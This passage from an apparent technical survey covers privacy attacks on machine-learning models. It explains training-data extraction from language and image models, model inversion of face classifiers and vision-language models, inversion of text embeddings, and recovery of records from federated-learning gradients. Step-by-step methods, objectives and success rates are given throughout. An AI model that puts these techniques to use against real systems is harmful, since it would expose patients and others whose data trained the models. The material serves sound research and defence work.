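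Luo and colleagues prove that splitting the steps more finely cannot lower the chance of exact recovery if the order stays the same and more correct context never makes the model worse. In one of their examples, LLaDA-8B produced a wrong email address in one step and the real one in six. They also found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal data than left-to-right models. That comparison gave both kinds of model only the text before the missing details. A diffusion model can also use the text after them, so an attacker who has a form with only the name blanked out could recover it more often than these results suggest.

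Image generators also reproduce training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model, with the captions of about 350,000 heavily duplicated training images. The model produced near matches for roughly a hundred of them.

Most images are safe from this attack because the model is far smaller than its training data. In a 2022 remark that Lemley and Cooper quote, the former head of Stability AI, which developed the model, said that training had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is at most two bytes per image, so the model can keep detailed copies of only a tiny fraction of them. Duplicated images are the most likely to be kept.

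Later work includes methods for preventing such copies during generation, such as the one in *Steering Away from Memorization*. Extraction would be harder to judge with medical scans. Two healthy chests look much alike, so a generated CT slice could closely resemble a training scan without being a copy. As with text, the generated slice should be compared with scans of patients outside the training data.

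### From books to personal data

Famous books are close to a worst case for memorization. Because websites quote them and pirates copy them, a training set may contain them many times, while a patient's discharge letter might appear only once. Even a published book in the training data is not always memorized: Llama 3.1 70B retained almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Extraction was also impractical for the GPT-2-style models in the previous section, which made only one pass through their training data.

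The Wikipedia result (0.74% of passages reproduced) is probably a better guide to the risk for private text than the result for books, though it is still an overestimate because other sites copy Wikipedia. Fine-tuning raises the risk again because training on the same notes several times recreates the repetition that makes books easy to extract.

Privacy also differs from copyright in that much shorter passages can do harm. Thirty-seven words of a novel are of little use to a pirate, but a single word can reveal a diagnosis, and the 50-token test would miss it. A strict length requirement makes sense for ordinary prose, where short phrases are predictable, but a telephone number is short and unpredictable. If a model completes a patient's name with the correct seven digits, the chance of doing so by random guessing is one in ten million.

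An auditor can apply matched controls here too, by comparing the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to several thousand random numbers in the same format. An attacker may also need less text to start from. Extracting a passage from a book may require the preceding 50 tokens, but a name and the label "Telephone:" might be enough for a hospital form, because such forms have standard wording.

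### Are the weights a copy?

If a model can generate a long passage word for word, its weights must encode that passage somehow. In an earlier essay, Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that a model is like a blurry compressed picture of its training data in which some parts are perfectly sharp. Whether the law should call the sharp parts copies is a separate question. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that many studies do not clearly distinguish memorization, a technical property, from copying, a legal concept.

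Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of copyrighted song lyrics, a ruling that was under appeal in January 2026. A British court found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have not yet addressed the question.

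If a model's weights contain a copy of a text, downloading them to a company's server makes another copy, even if nobody prompts the model for the text. Fair use, a US exception to copyright, might still excuse that copying. Lemley said in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask for the destruction of infringing copies.

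Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under this test, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that an attacker can extract within 100,000 attempts per passage would matter more than the 68.5% that the model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper consider this test the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

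For data security, the larger figure is the safer guide, because how much an attacker can extract depends on the method, and methods improve. The search for probable continuations described above recovered passages making up 1.8% of the novel that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Someone who downloads the weights can also apply any later method, without the provider's filters, and the developer cannot recall the file. This supports the earlier conclusion that weights should inherit the classification of their training data. A hospital should also keep a record of every copy of a fine-tuned model, and of every model derived from it, in case it has to delete them.

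This rule still applies when an extraction test finds nothing. A passage that does not meet the test's threshold may still be stored in the weights in a form that the chosen prompt did not elicit.

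## Model inversion

Model inversion is a search for an input that explains a model's known output. For example, an attacker who knows that a face-recognition model has a label for a certain person can look for a picture that the model assigns to that label with high confidence, hoping it will resemble the person. Extraction is impossible here because the classifier outputs only labels and scores. Inversion can still work because the attacker produces the pictures and uses the classifier only to score them.

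Researchers use the term "model inversion" loosely. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the target can be a single record, a class of records or a whole distribution. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, notes that several attacks called inversion reconstruct a user's query rather than a training record. It also counts attribute inference, which fills in one missing detail about a known person, as partial inversion. The name comes from an attack on a single attribute, but most researchers now study attacks that start from a label and reconstruct a whole input.

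### Genes from drug doses

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, trained a linear model on 2,644 patients to predict the dose from genes, age, weight and other facts. They then ran it in reverse. Their attacker knows a patient's dose and background and wants to learn the gene variant:

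1. The attacker lists every complete patient profile that fits the known facts.
2. The model predicts a dose for each profile.
3. The attacker weights each profile by how common its values are in the population, and by how well the predicted dose fits the real one.
4. The attacker adds up the weights for each gene variant and picks the variant with the highest total.

In symbols, the score of a variant g is

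score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

The sum covers all profiles x that contain g, f(x) is the predicted dose, and π(y, f(x)) is the likelihood of the real dose y given that prediction. Each p is the share of the population with that value.

Suppose the attacker knows everything about a patient except the VKORC1 variant, which leaves three possible profiles. The patient takes 24 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

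| Variant | Share of population | Predicted weekly dose | Fit to the real dose | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.20 | 12% |
| A/G | 34% | 33 mg | 0.67 | 39% |
| A/A | 30% | 21 mg | 0.96 | 49% |

Without the model the best guess is G/G, and with it the best guess is A/A.

On the real data, guessing the most common VKORC1 variant was right 36% of the time, and the attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate. A model trained specifically to predict the gene was only about 5 points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing.

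Fredrikson and colleagues also tested the attack on patients whose records were not in the training data, and accuracy on VKORC1 fell by only 3 percentage points. Most of the attack's advantage therefore comes from the fact that people who need little warfarin often carry the A variant. An insurer who knows a patient's dose could use that link to guess the variant whether or not their record was in the study, so withholding the record would hardly have reduced the harm to the patient. Only the 3-point difference, which persisted when the researchers split the data in other ways, is evidence of leakage about the training patients in particular.

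Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a model, so it should remove the 3-point difference but does not necessarily hide the relationship between gene and dose. At strict settings, it removed the difference. It also cut the attack's advantage on VKORC1 to about 5 points, because the added noise obscured that relationship. In simulated clinical trials, using these models to set doses raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes by up to 26% compared with the usual fixed starting dose.

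### Searching for a face

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied inversion to face recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Warning Signs* (2019) reprints one of their reconstructions beside a training photograph of the same person. The attacker had only the person's name and access to a system that returned a confidence score. The objection to the warfarin result largely does not apply to faces, because general knowledge of human faces does not reveal what a particular stranger looks like, and the system has a label for that person only because its developer trained it on their pictures.

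Early attacks adjusted the picture's pixels directly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and most combinations of them look like noise, including many that a classifier confidently labels as a person. Since 2020 attackers have therefore usually searched with an image generator trained on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic face, so the attacker has only to find a good code. The search has four steps:

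1. The attacker chooses a target output, such as the label for one person.
2. The attacker generates faces from random codes, often thousands of them, and keeps those to which the attacked model gives the highest probability of being the target.
3. For each remaining code, the attacker computes which small change would raise that probability most, makes the change and repeats.
4. The attacker crops or otherwise alters the finished pictures at random and keeps those that still score well, because a face that depends on exact pixel values is probably an accident.

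Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, write the objective as

z* = argmin over z of [ L_id(T(G(z)), c) + γ × L_prior(z; G) ]

Here z is the latent code, G the generator, T the attacked model and c the target. The identity loss L_id is small when T assigns a high probability to the picture showing c. In its simplest form, it is the negative logarithm of that probability, as in language-model training. The prior loss L_prior penalizes unrealistic pictures, and γ sets the weight of this penalty.

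The generator supplies the skin, lighting and other details that make the picture a plausible face. The attacked model indicates only how closely each face matches the target and, if the attacker has the weights, the direction in which to change it. With black-box access, the search is harder but still possible. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes attacks that need only the predicted label. They estimate a direction by making small changes and checking when the label changes.

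The success of a model inversion attack can depend heavily on the generator used to reconstruct the images. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reassessed one attack on one type of classifier with two generators. It counted a reconstruction as successful if Gemini 2.0, a Google model that handles images and text, classified it as showing the target. The success rate was 34% with a generator trained on ordinary photographs and 1.6% with one trained on portraits from works of art. The attacked model can recognize a good match, but the attacker needs a generator that can produce one. Even with a good generator, reconstructions often lack fine detail (*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

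### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in words, so the attacker searches for an image that makes it produce a chosen sentence. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of this attack. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, MiniGPT-v2 and InternVL2.5, to answer the question "Who is the person in the image?" with a name. Their attacker has the model's weights, the question and the name, and uses an image generator trained on public photographs to search for the face.

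A name usually consists of several tokens, and each has its own loss. The researchers compared four ways of using these losses. The table gives results for LLaVA on FaceScrub, a collection of about 107,000 pictures of 530 well-known people, with Gemini as the judge.

| Variant | How it updates the picture | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | One update for each token in turn, then starting again from the first | 44.3% |
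| Convergent token-based | Many updates for one token before moving to the next | 31.2% |
| Sequence-based | One update on the average loss of all the tokens | 59.2% |
| Attention-weighted | One update on a weighted average of the losses | 61.0% |

The last variant addresses a problem with names. After "Candace Cameron", a language model can often predict "Bure" without looking at the picture, so the loss on that token says little about the face. The attack therefore measures how much attention the model pays to the picture as it predicts each token, and weights the losses accordingly:

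βᵢ = αᵢ / (α₁ + … + α_m)

where αᵢ is the attention to the picture at token i and m is the number of tokens. If the three parts of a name had attention values of 6, 3 and 1, their losses would count for 60%, 30% and 10%. The attack recalculates the weights at every step.

The weighting improved the results only modestly. Over three repetitions, the sequence-based attack averaged 57.8% and the weighted one 59.5%, with standard deviations of about one point. Evaluation with a conventional classifier showed a clearer gain, from 33.5% to 37.8%. The choice of loss mattered more. With the negative logarithm of the probability, the sequence-based attack reached only 41%, because that loss gives a weaker signal as the model becomes confident. The better results came from raising the raw score that the model computes before softmax.

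Human judges compared the weighted attack's reconstructions with real pictures and accepted between 53.42% and 61.21% of them as matches, depending on the model and dataset. The highest figure was for LLaVA on CelebA, another collection of celebrity pictures. CelebA doesn't include names, so Nguyen and colleagues assigned a random name to each of 1,000 people. LLaVA must therefore have learned which name went with which face during fine-tuning.

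#### Where a frozen encoder leaves the private signal

An ordinary face classifier learns private visual features throughout its weights. Many developers of vision-language models instead freeze the image encoder and train only the projector and language model that follow it. The encoder therefore converts a private photograph into the same embedding as it did before fine-tuning, while the projector and language model learn to respond to similar embeddings with a particular name. An inversion attack has to find a face whose embedding triggers that name, so it relies on what the projector and language model have learned and uses the encoder only to convert candidate faces into embeddings.

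Freezing the encoder therefore does not protect the people in the fine-tuning data. A hospital that used a public encoder and released only its own projector and language model would still release the parts that link faces to names. Freezing does limit how much detail an attacker can recover, because the later parts never receive what the encoder discards. An encoder trained on private scans before it was frozen, as in the radiology model described earlier, remains a separate risk.

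#### Models as released

Fine-tuning a model to name a few hundred people makes it easier to attack, so Nguyen and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-v1.6 and MiniGPT-v2 in their released form. They searched for faces that made the models answer with a celebrity's name, such as "Beyoncé". They show reconstructions that resemble training pictures of the same people, but give no success rate. The likeness may also not come from those particular pictures, because the web has many pictures of celebrities and the encoder may have learned their faces long before the final training. The test shows that the attack can work on a released model, but it does not establish how often it works, or whether it works for someone with only a few pictures in the data.

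### Judging a resemblance

Most inversion studies judge reconstructions with a second classifier rather than with human reviewers. This classifier is trained on the same private pictures as the attacked model, and the attack counts as a success if the classifier assigns the reconstruction to the target. Ho and colleagues argue that this makes attacks look much better than they are. An attack that maximizes the attacked model's confidence can produce an adversarial example, a picture that the model assigns to the target although a person would see someone else. Two classifiers trained on the same data for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so the second often assigns the picture to the target too.

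The researchers tested this on FaceScrub with reconstructions that did not resemble their targets. The second classifier still identified 89% of them as the target. When given ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random target, it identified the stranger as that target less than 1% of the time. The failed reconstructions evidently contained something that classifiers respond to but people do not.

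Their alternative is to show Gemini the reconstruction alongside four real pictures of the target and ask whether they show the same person. On real photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching sets and 4% of mismatched ones. ChatGPT-5 was less useful because it refused more than three quarters of the questions.

Ho and colleagues then rescored 27 published attack configurations with Gemini. In one, the success rate was 91% when scored by the classifier and 28% when scored by Gemini. The classifier had accepted 95% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90% of those it rejected, so the classifier's score was almost useless as a measure of resemblance. Across the configurations, the classifier accepted up to 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, and no attack reached an 80% success rate when scored by Gemini. The attack with the art-portrait generator had a conventional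 score of 72.5% but a success rate of 1.6% when scored by Gemini.

Gemini is not a perfect judge either. Nguyen and colleagues used all three kinds of scoring on the same attack:

| Model and data | People | Gemini | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, FaceScrub | 56.9% | 61.0% | 37.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2, FaceScrub | 57.2% | 47.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FaceScrub | 54.5% | 32.0% | 13.2% |
| InternVL2.5, FaceScrub | 53.4% | 55.1% | 25.1% |
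| LLaVA, CelebA | 61.2% | 67.1% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA, dog breeds | 55.4% | 78.1% | 56.2% |

Here the classifier usually gives the lowest score, not the highest. This fits the explanation of shared mistakes, because a vision-language model differs from the classifier in design and task, so a picture that exploits one's quirks is less likely to exploit the other's. The human scores for the four FaceScrub models are within four points of each other, while Gemini's range from 32% to 61%. People may judge more reliably, or they may tend to say yes to any face of about the right age and sex. Asking them to compare each reconstruction with photographs of a similar-looking stranger would show which, and without that comparison 61.21% is hard to interpret.

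The results also depend on how the second classifier was trained. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and with one trained to resist adversarial examples, which relies more on visible facial structure. Switching from the ordinary classifier to the resistant one lowered the measured success rate from 82% to 46% for an undefended model, but raised it from 43% to 90% for a model that had itself been trained to resist adversarial examples. A single score can therefore be too high or too low, and a comparison between two attacked models may depend on which classifier is used for scoring.

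### A likeness is not a record

A recognizable reconstruction could be a stored training photograph, a composite of many photographs, or a face that the generator would have drawn anyway. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports two experiments that provide evidence against the first possibility.

In one experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could learn them only by memorizing each picture. The network labeled 99.6% of the pictures correctly, but inversion failed. They conclude that memorization does not cause this kind of exposure. A more cautious conclusion is that inversion does not retrieve memorized pictures. After shuffling, each label covered unrelated people, so there was no common face for the search to find. The same network could still be very vulnerable to membership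 inference.

In the other experiment, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every picture before training. The conventional classifier still assigned 59% of the reconstructions to the right person, compared with 63% of those from an equally accurate model trained on complete pictures. Its score may be inflated, but a separate measure of facial similarity also found the two sets of reconstructions about equally close to the real pictures. The attacked model never received most of the pixels, so the missing skin, hair and background must have come largely from the generator.

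This evidence best fits the view that model inversion produces a composite of a person's pictures. FaceScrub has about 200 pictures per person, and a classifier learns what they have in common and what distinguishes them from everyone else's. The attacker's search finds a generated face with the same characteristics. Deleting one of the 200 pictures would probably change little, while deleting all of them would remove what the attacker is looking for. Membership inference and extraction depend much more on the individual record.

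The generator's contribution is harder to separate from the attacked model's. One could repeat the attack with a different generator, since features that appear both times are more likely to come from the attacked model. One could also search for a name the model never learned and count how often judges see a resemblance to a person chosen at random. This is the same principle as the matched controls for text.

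A likeness can do harm, because someone who knows only a patient's name could use it to recognize the patient in the street. But a likeness is poor evidence that a particular photograph was in the training data, and it does not show where the photograph was taken or what the person was wearing. By contrast, the near copies researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion matched specific training images.

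The privacy risk also depends on what the label refers to. If a hospital's model labels chest scans "pleural effusion", thousands of patients share that label, and inverting it should produce a typical scan that identifies nobody. If the hospital trained a model to answer with a patient's name or number, each label would refer to one person, and the attack would target that person. Nguyen and colleagues tested only faces and dog breeds and left medical images to future work, so their success rates may not carry over to scans.

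### Defences that mislead the search

Developers can train a model in ways that make inversion harder. Zhang and colleagues examined three such defences. BiDO reduces how strongly the model's internal representations depend on the input picture, MIDRE erases random patches of the training pictures, and negative label smoothing changes the training targets so that the model becomes more confident. All three made the model overconfident about faces outside its training data. An undefended model gave its top guess for such a face an average probability of 0.42, and the defended models gave 0.60, 0.88 and 0.90.

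This overconfidence stops the search early, though the private information may still be in the weights. The attacker starts from faces that do not resemble the target and needs the probability to rise as the resemblance improves. If the model is already nearly certain about a poor match, the probability can barely rise and no longer guides the search. Dividing a defended model's raw scores by a larger constant before softmax, which makes it less confident but leaves its answers unchanged, raised the attack's success from under 30% to 84%. An attacker with the weights could make the same adjustment.

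The defence also creates a risk for anyone who uses the model. A security system that compares visitors with a watchlist should reject unknown faces, but a model that is overconfident about strangers may match an innocent visitor to someone on the list.

Smith and colleagues tested defences more generally by making the attacker adapt. They kept the generator and the attacked models, changed the loss, and made the steps of the search ten times as large. On FaceScrub, the conventional success rate for one common architecture changed as follows:

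| Training method | Standard attack | Best of the standard and adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID, which plants decoy patterns | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI, which trains fewer weights on private data | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% |

These percentages come from the kind of classifier that Ho and colleagues criticize, so they probably overstate how many reconstructions a person would recognize. The same study can overstate leakage by using a lenient classifier and understate it by using a weak attack. For negative label smoothing, the adapted attack's reconstructions were also much closer to the real faces on a separate similarity measure, so at least part of the increase reflects better images.

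Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a less demanding defence that does not make the model overconfident. In their experiments, it cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 11% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. However, they used two published attacks at their usual settings, and Smith and colleagues had found a month earlier that adapting the attack nearly doubled its success rate against Mixup. The two groups trained their models differently, so Zhang and colleagues' method may be stronger. Until someone tests it against an adapted attack, the 11% figure applies only to attackers who do not adapt.

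Anti-adversarial training resisted the attacks best. Torp and colleagues devised it to test their explanation of why defences work. Classifiers use some features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and others that are too faint to notice but help to tell people apart. A generator can build a recognizable picture from the visible features but can do little with the faint ones. The method therefore adds a faint pattern to a picture of one person that makes the model classify it as another, then trains the model to label the altered picture as the second person.

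The resulting model recognizes ordinary photographs well but is extremely vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to them. When Zhang and colleagues let an adversary change each pixel by 0.05% of its brightness range, the model's accuracy fell to zero, while an undefended model still got 85% right. Smith and colleagues therefore treat it as an experimental tool, not a practical defence. Among the other training methods they tested, inversion generally recovered more from models that better resisted such tampering. Smith and colleagues do not settle whether any practical defence can avoid that trade-off.

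## Recovering inputs from embeddings and training updates

Model inversion starts from a label and produces a likeness, but an attacker who holds numbers computed from a particular text or picture can often recover more. Generative systems produce two kinds of such numbers that operators have often treated as harmless: the embeddings that a retrieval store keeps of every document, and the training updates shared in federated learning. In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records, and each sends out the changes that training made to its copy.

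### Guessing a text from its embedding

A company may rent a vector database, a service that stores embeddings and finds the ones closest to a query, and send it only embeddings while keeping the documents in-house. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested whether someone with the embeddings could recover the documents. Their method, vec2text, assumes that the attacker can also run the embedding model, which for a commercial model means buying ordinary access:

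1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings guesses a text from the target embedding.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess.
3. A second language model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, keeping a correction only if its embedding is closer to the target.

An attacker who reconstructs text from an embedding can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the two embeddings, whereas one who reconstructs a face from a label has no such check. Two different texts almost never have the same embedding, so a perfect match means the guess is almost certainly the original text.

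The first guess matched none of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of them exactly, and tracking several candidate texts at once raised this to 92%. The table gives the best results for each kind of text.

| Text | Embedding model | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | GTR-base, an open model | 92% |
| Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 60.9% |
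| Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 8% |
| Clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens | GTR-base | 26% |

Longer texts are harder to recover because an embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is. Even at 81 tokens, the attack recovered most of the words. It also recovered 89% of the full names in the clinical notes, which came from intensive care and had invented names in place of the real ones. An exact-match rate alone can therefore understate the harm to a patient.

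Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment and recovered 94% of the Wikipedia passages. They also found that an attack model works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The only attack model they could obtain for OpenAI embeddings, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered 4.8% of the 32-token passages. It recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of hard ones. A language model could not guess many of these passwords just by producing fluent text, so the embeddings must carry some of the exact spelling.

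Newer commercial models are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Training took about 62 hours on five GPUs. With only five rounds of correction, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions, all 60 to 80 characters long. The health prompts were not patient records, and many had a stock opening such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with mismatched embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the 47.4% came from the embedding rather than from guessing common phrases.

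### Embeddings from an unknown model

Someone who steals a vector database may not know which model produced it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes newer methods that need few leaked embeddings or no prior training, but they still query the victim's embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that does not need to query that model.

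The method relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar ways. A report on a pleural effusion lies closer to other chest reports than to an invoice, whichever model computed the embeddings. The attacker takes the stolen embeddings and a second collection, made from unrelated public texts with a known model, and trains a network to translate one kind into the other. No text has to appear in both collections. Training enforces three conditions:

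- A second network cannot tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding there and back returns roughly the original.
- Texts that were close together before translation remain close afterwards.

The attacker can then apply an inversion method built for the known model.

On Wikipedia-based text, the translated embedding's nearest match among 8,192 candidates was the correct one more than 90% of the time for 18 of 20 model pairs. On patient records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair. The method also needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, 50,000 worked nearly as well as a million, but with 10,000 the match was correct only 1% of the time.

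Jha and colleagues inverted the translated embeddings of 50 emails and asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. For the best model pairs, as many as 80% did. This figure, the study's best known, counts emails that leaked any information, not emails recovered word for word. In one example, an email to John about trades came back as a text about future transactions and "John G". That could still help a competitor, but it is far less than vec2text recovers from a short passage.

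### Noise, encryption and deletion

Owners can add random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry lowered search quality by about 2% and cut the attack's word-overlap score to 13% of its original value. More noise severely reduced search quality. Seputis and colleagues instead rounded each entry to 8 bits. On one collection, the overlap score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 with no change in search quality, but on short questions from Quora it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

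Neither defence was tested against an attack trained to overcome it. An attacker who knows that the owner rounds embeddings can round the training examples too, and the attacks on face classifiers showed how much adapting an attack to a defence can help. These results are therefore better evidence that vec2text is fragile than that noise or rounding removes the private information.

Stronger protection makes embeddings less useful or retrieval more laborious. *SHARD* (2026), which compares defences, notes that noise with a formal differential-privacy guarantee greatly reduces the usefulness of embeddings. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) cites a perturbation scheme in which the software must fetch 108 to 571 candidates to be reasonably sure of including the true top ten. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private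 Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling the embeddings to a standard length.

Vendors usually encrypt embeddings on disk and in transit, which does not affect search results. Disk encryption stops a thief who takes only the drive, but the database holds the embeddings unencrypted in memory and returns them to anyone with suitable query access.

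Deleting an embedding can also fail to erase it, because many vector databases hide it from searches but leave it in the index file. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports deleting 500 embeddings from ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and then reading all 500 from the disk. In a test on 98 biographies, vec2text recovered 25.5% of the people's names from such embeddings. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, but nobody had adapted the attack to them.

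When the researchers encrypted the deleted embeddings and discarded the key, vec2text recovered no personal details. The step took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. This method works only if the key is erased, but an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database program, can leave the key readable on the disk.

### Faces and voices

Researchers could reconstruct images from a network's numerical outputs, with some loss of detail, before they could do the same for text. But an attacker may not need to reconstruct a photograph to identify the person in it. Chakraborttii and colleagues identified the right person 99% of the time from deleted CLIP embeddings of photographs of 158 people, by comparing them with labelled embeddings. This attack requires other photographs of the same people. The same comparison would identify speakers from voice embeddings computed to tell people apart.

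Translating embeddings between models is less reliable for CLIP. Jha and colleagues matched between 0% and 72% of its embeddings correctly, and they tested only captions and other text. Their results therefore do not show that someone could reconstruct a scan from an image embedding of unknown origin.

### Reading a record off a gradient

Federated learning trains a model without collecting private data in one place. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes it as a way to reduce privacy risks because raw data stays with its owners. In each round, a server sends the current weights to the participants, who train on their own records and return updates. The server averages these updates to produce the weights for the next round.

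The simplest update is a gradient, which has one number for each weight and gives the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Suppose a hospital trains a one-layer model to predict the length of a patient's stay from three inputs: age in decades, number of drugs and number of previous admissions. The weights are 0.5, 1 and 1, and the model adds a constant of 1, called the bias. For a 60-year-old who takes three drugs and has been admitted once before,

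prediction = 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 = 8 days

The patient stayed 6 days, so the error is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times its input, and the gradient for the bias is the error itself:

gradient = (2 × 6, 2 × 3, 2 × 1) = (12, 6, 2), and 2 for the bias

Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives 6, 3 and 1, which is the patient's record. The server can do this without having the length of stay or even the weights.

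A second patient is 40, takes one drug, has no previous admissions and stayed 5 days. The model predicts 4 days, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−4, −1, 0), with −1 for the bias. The average over both patients is (4, 2.5, 1), with 0.5 for the bias. The same division now gives 8, 5 and 2, which describes an 80-year-old on five drugs with two previous admissions and matches neither patient.

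Averaging defeats this calculation, but a real network has thousands of neurons in each layer, and if one of them responds to only one record in the batch, an attacker can still recover that record from that neuron's gradient. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes attacks that use this kind of structure to recover inputs exactly from fully connected layers.

### Matching gradients

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack in 2019. As *Learning to Invert* (2022) explains, the attacker starts with dummy data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the observed one:

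x* = argmin over x of ‖∇L(x, y) − g‖²

Here g is the observed gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient for the dummy input x and label y, and the search usually adjusts both x and y. The search works best for images, because the attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the match improves. Text can't be adjusted this gradually, because no word is halfway between "left" and "right".

*DAGER* (2024) avoids the problem by testing which tokens could have produced the gradient. With it, a server can recover batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. But the test stops working once the number of tokens in the batch approaches the model's hidden dimension, the length of its internal representation of each token. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, eight notes of 512 tokens would reach that limit.

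### Recovering other participants' sentences

In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, reported recovering up to 80.2% of private sentences exactly from averaged updates. The attacker is one of the participants and follows the rules. The difference between the old and new weights reveals the average gradient G. If c participants contributed equally, the attacker can remove its own gradient, G_own, and obtain the average of the others:

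R = (c × G − G_own) / (c − 1)

The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker lists the tokens in the others' texts. In models with a separate table of input embeddings, training changes only the rows for tokens that occurred.
2. The attacker assembles candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by how fluent the model finds each sentence.
3. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and checks whether R contains it.
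4. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches again, because fainter traces are now easier to find.

In a typical run, the update combined 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens each. The first pass recovered 51 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100. The method also recovered names, telephone numbers and a home address from company emails. Step 1 alone identified 866 of 921 distinct tokens. Identifying tokens could be enough to reveal that another hospital treats patients with a rare drug.

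These experiments used small or older models, and the full method requires a model that runs the two main parts of each layer in parallel. On GPT-2, which lacks that design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, 38 of them correct. On the larger Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32.

### Batch size, local steps and secure aggregation

Individual sentences are harder to recover from larger updates. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 41–43% with 512 sentences of eight tokens, and almost nothing with the largest updates. Longer texts were also harder to recover. In batches of 32 emails, recovery was complete up to 48 tokens but dropped sharply at 96, where a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. A hospital that trains on thousands of full-length notes per round is therefore much less exposed than one would expect from the 80% figure. A small clinic contributing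 a few short messages may be close to the tested conditions.

Participants often take several training steps before sending an update. Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of step count and learning rate, although extra steps should make recovery harder because the weights move after each one and the attacker cannot compute every gradient from the weights the server sent out. If the steps are small, the weights hardly move, and the combined update still resembles a single gradient. The result may not hold for long local training with large steps.

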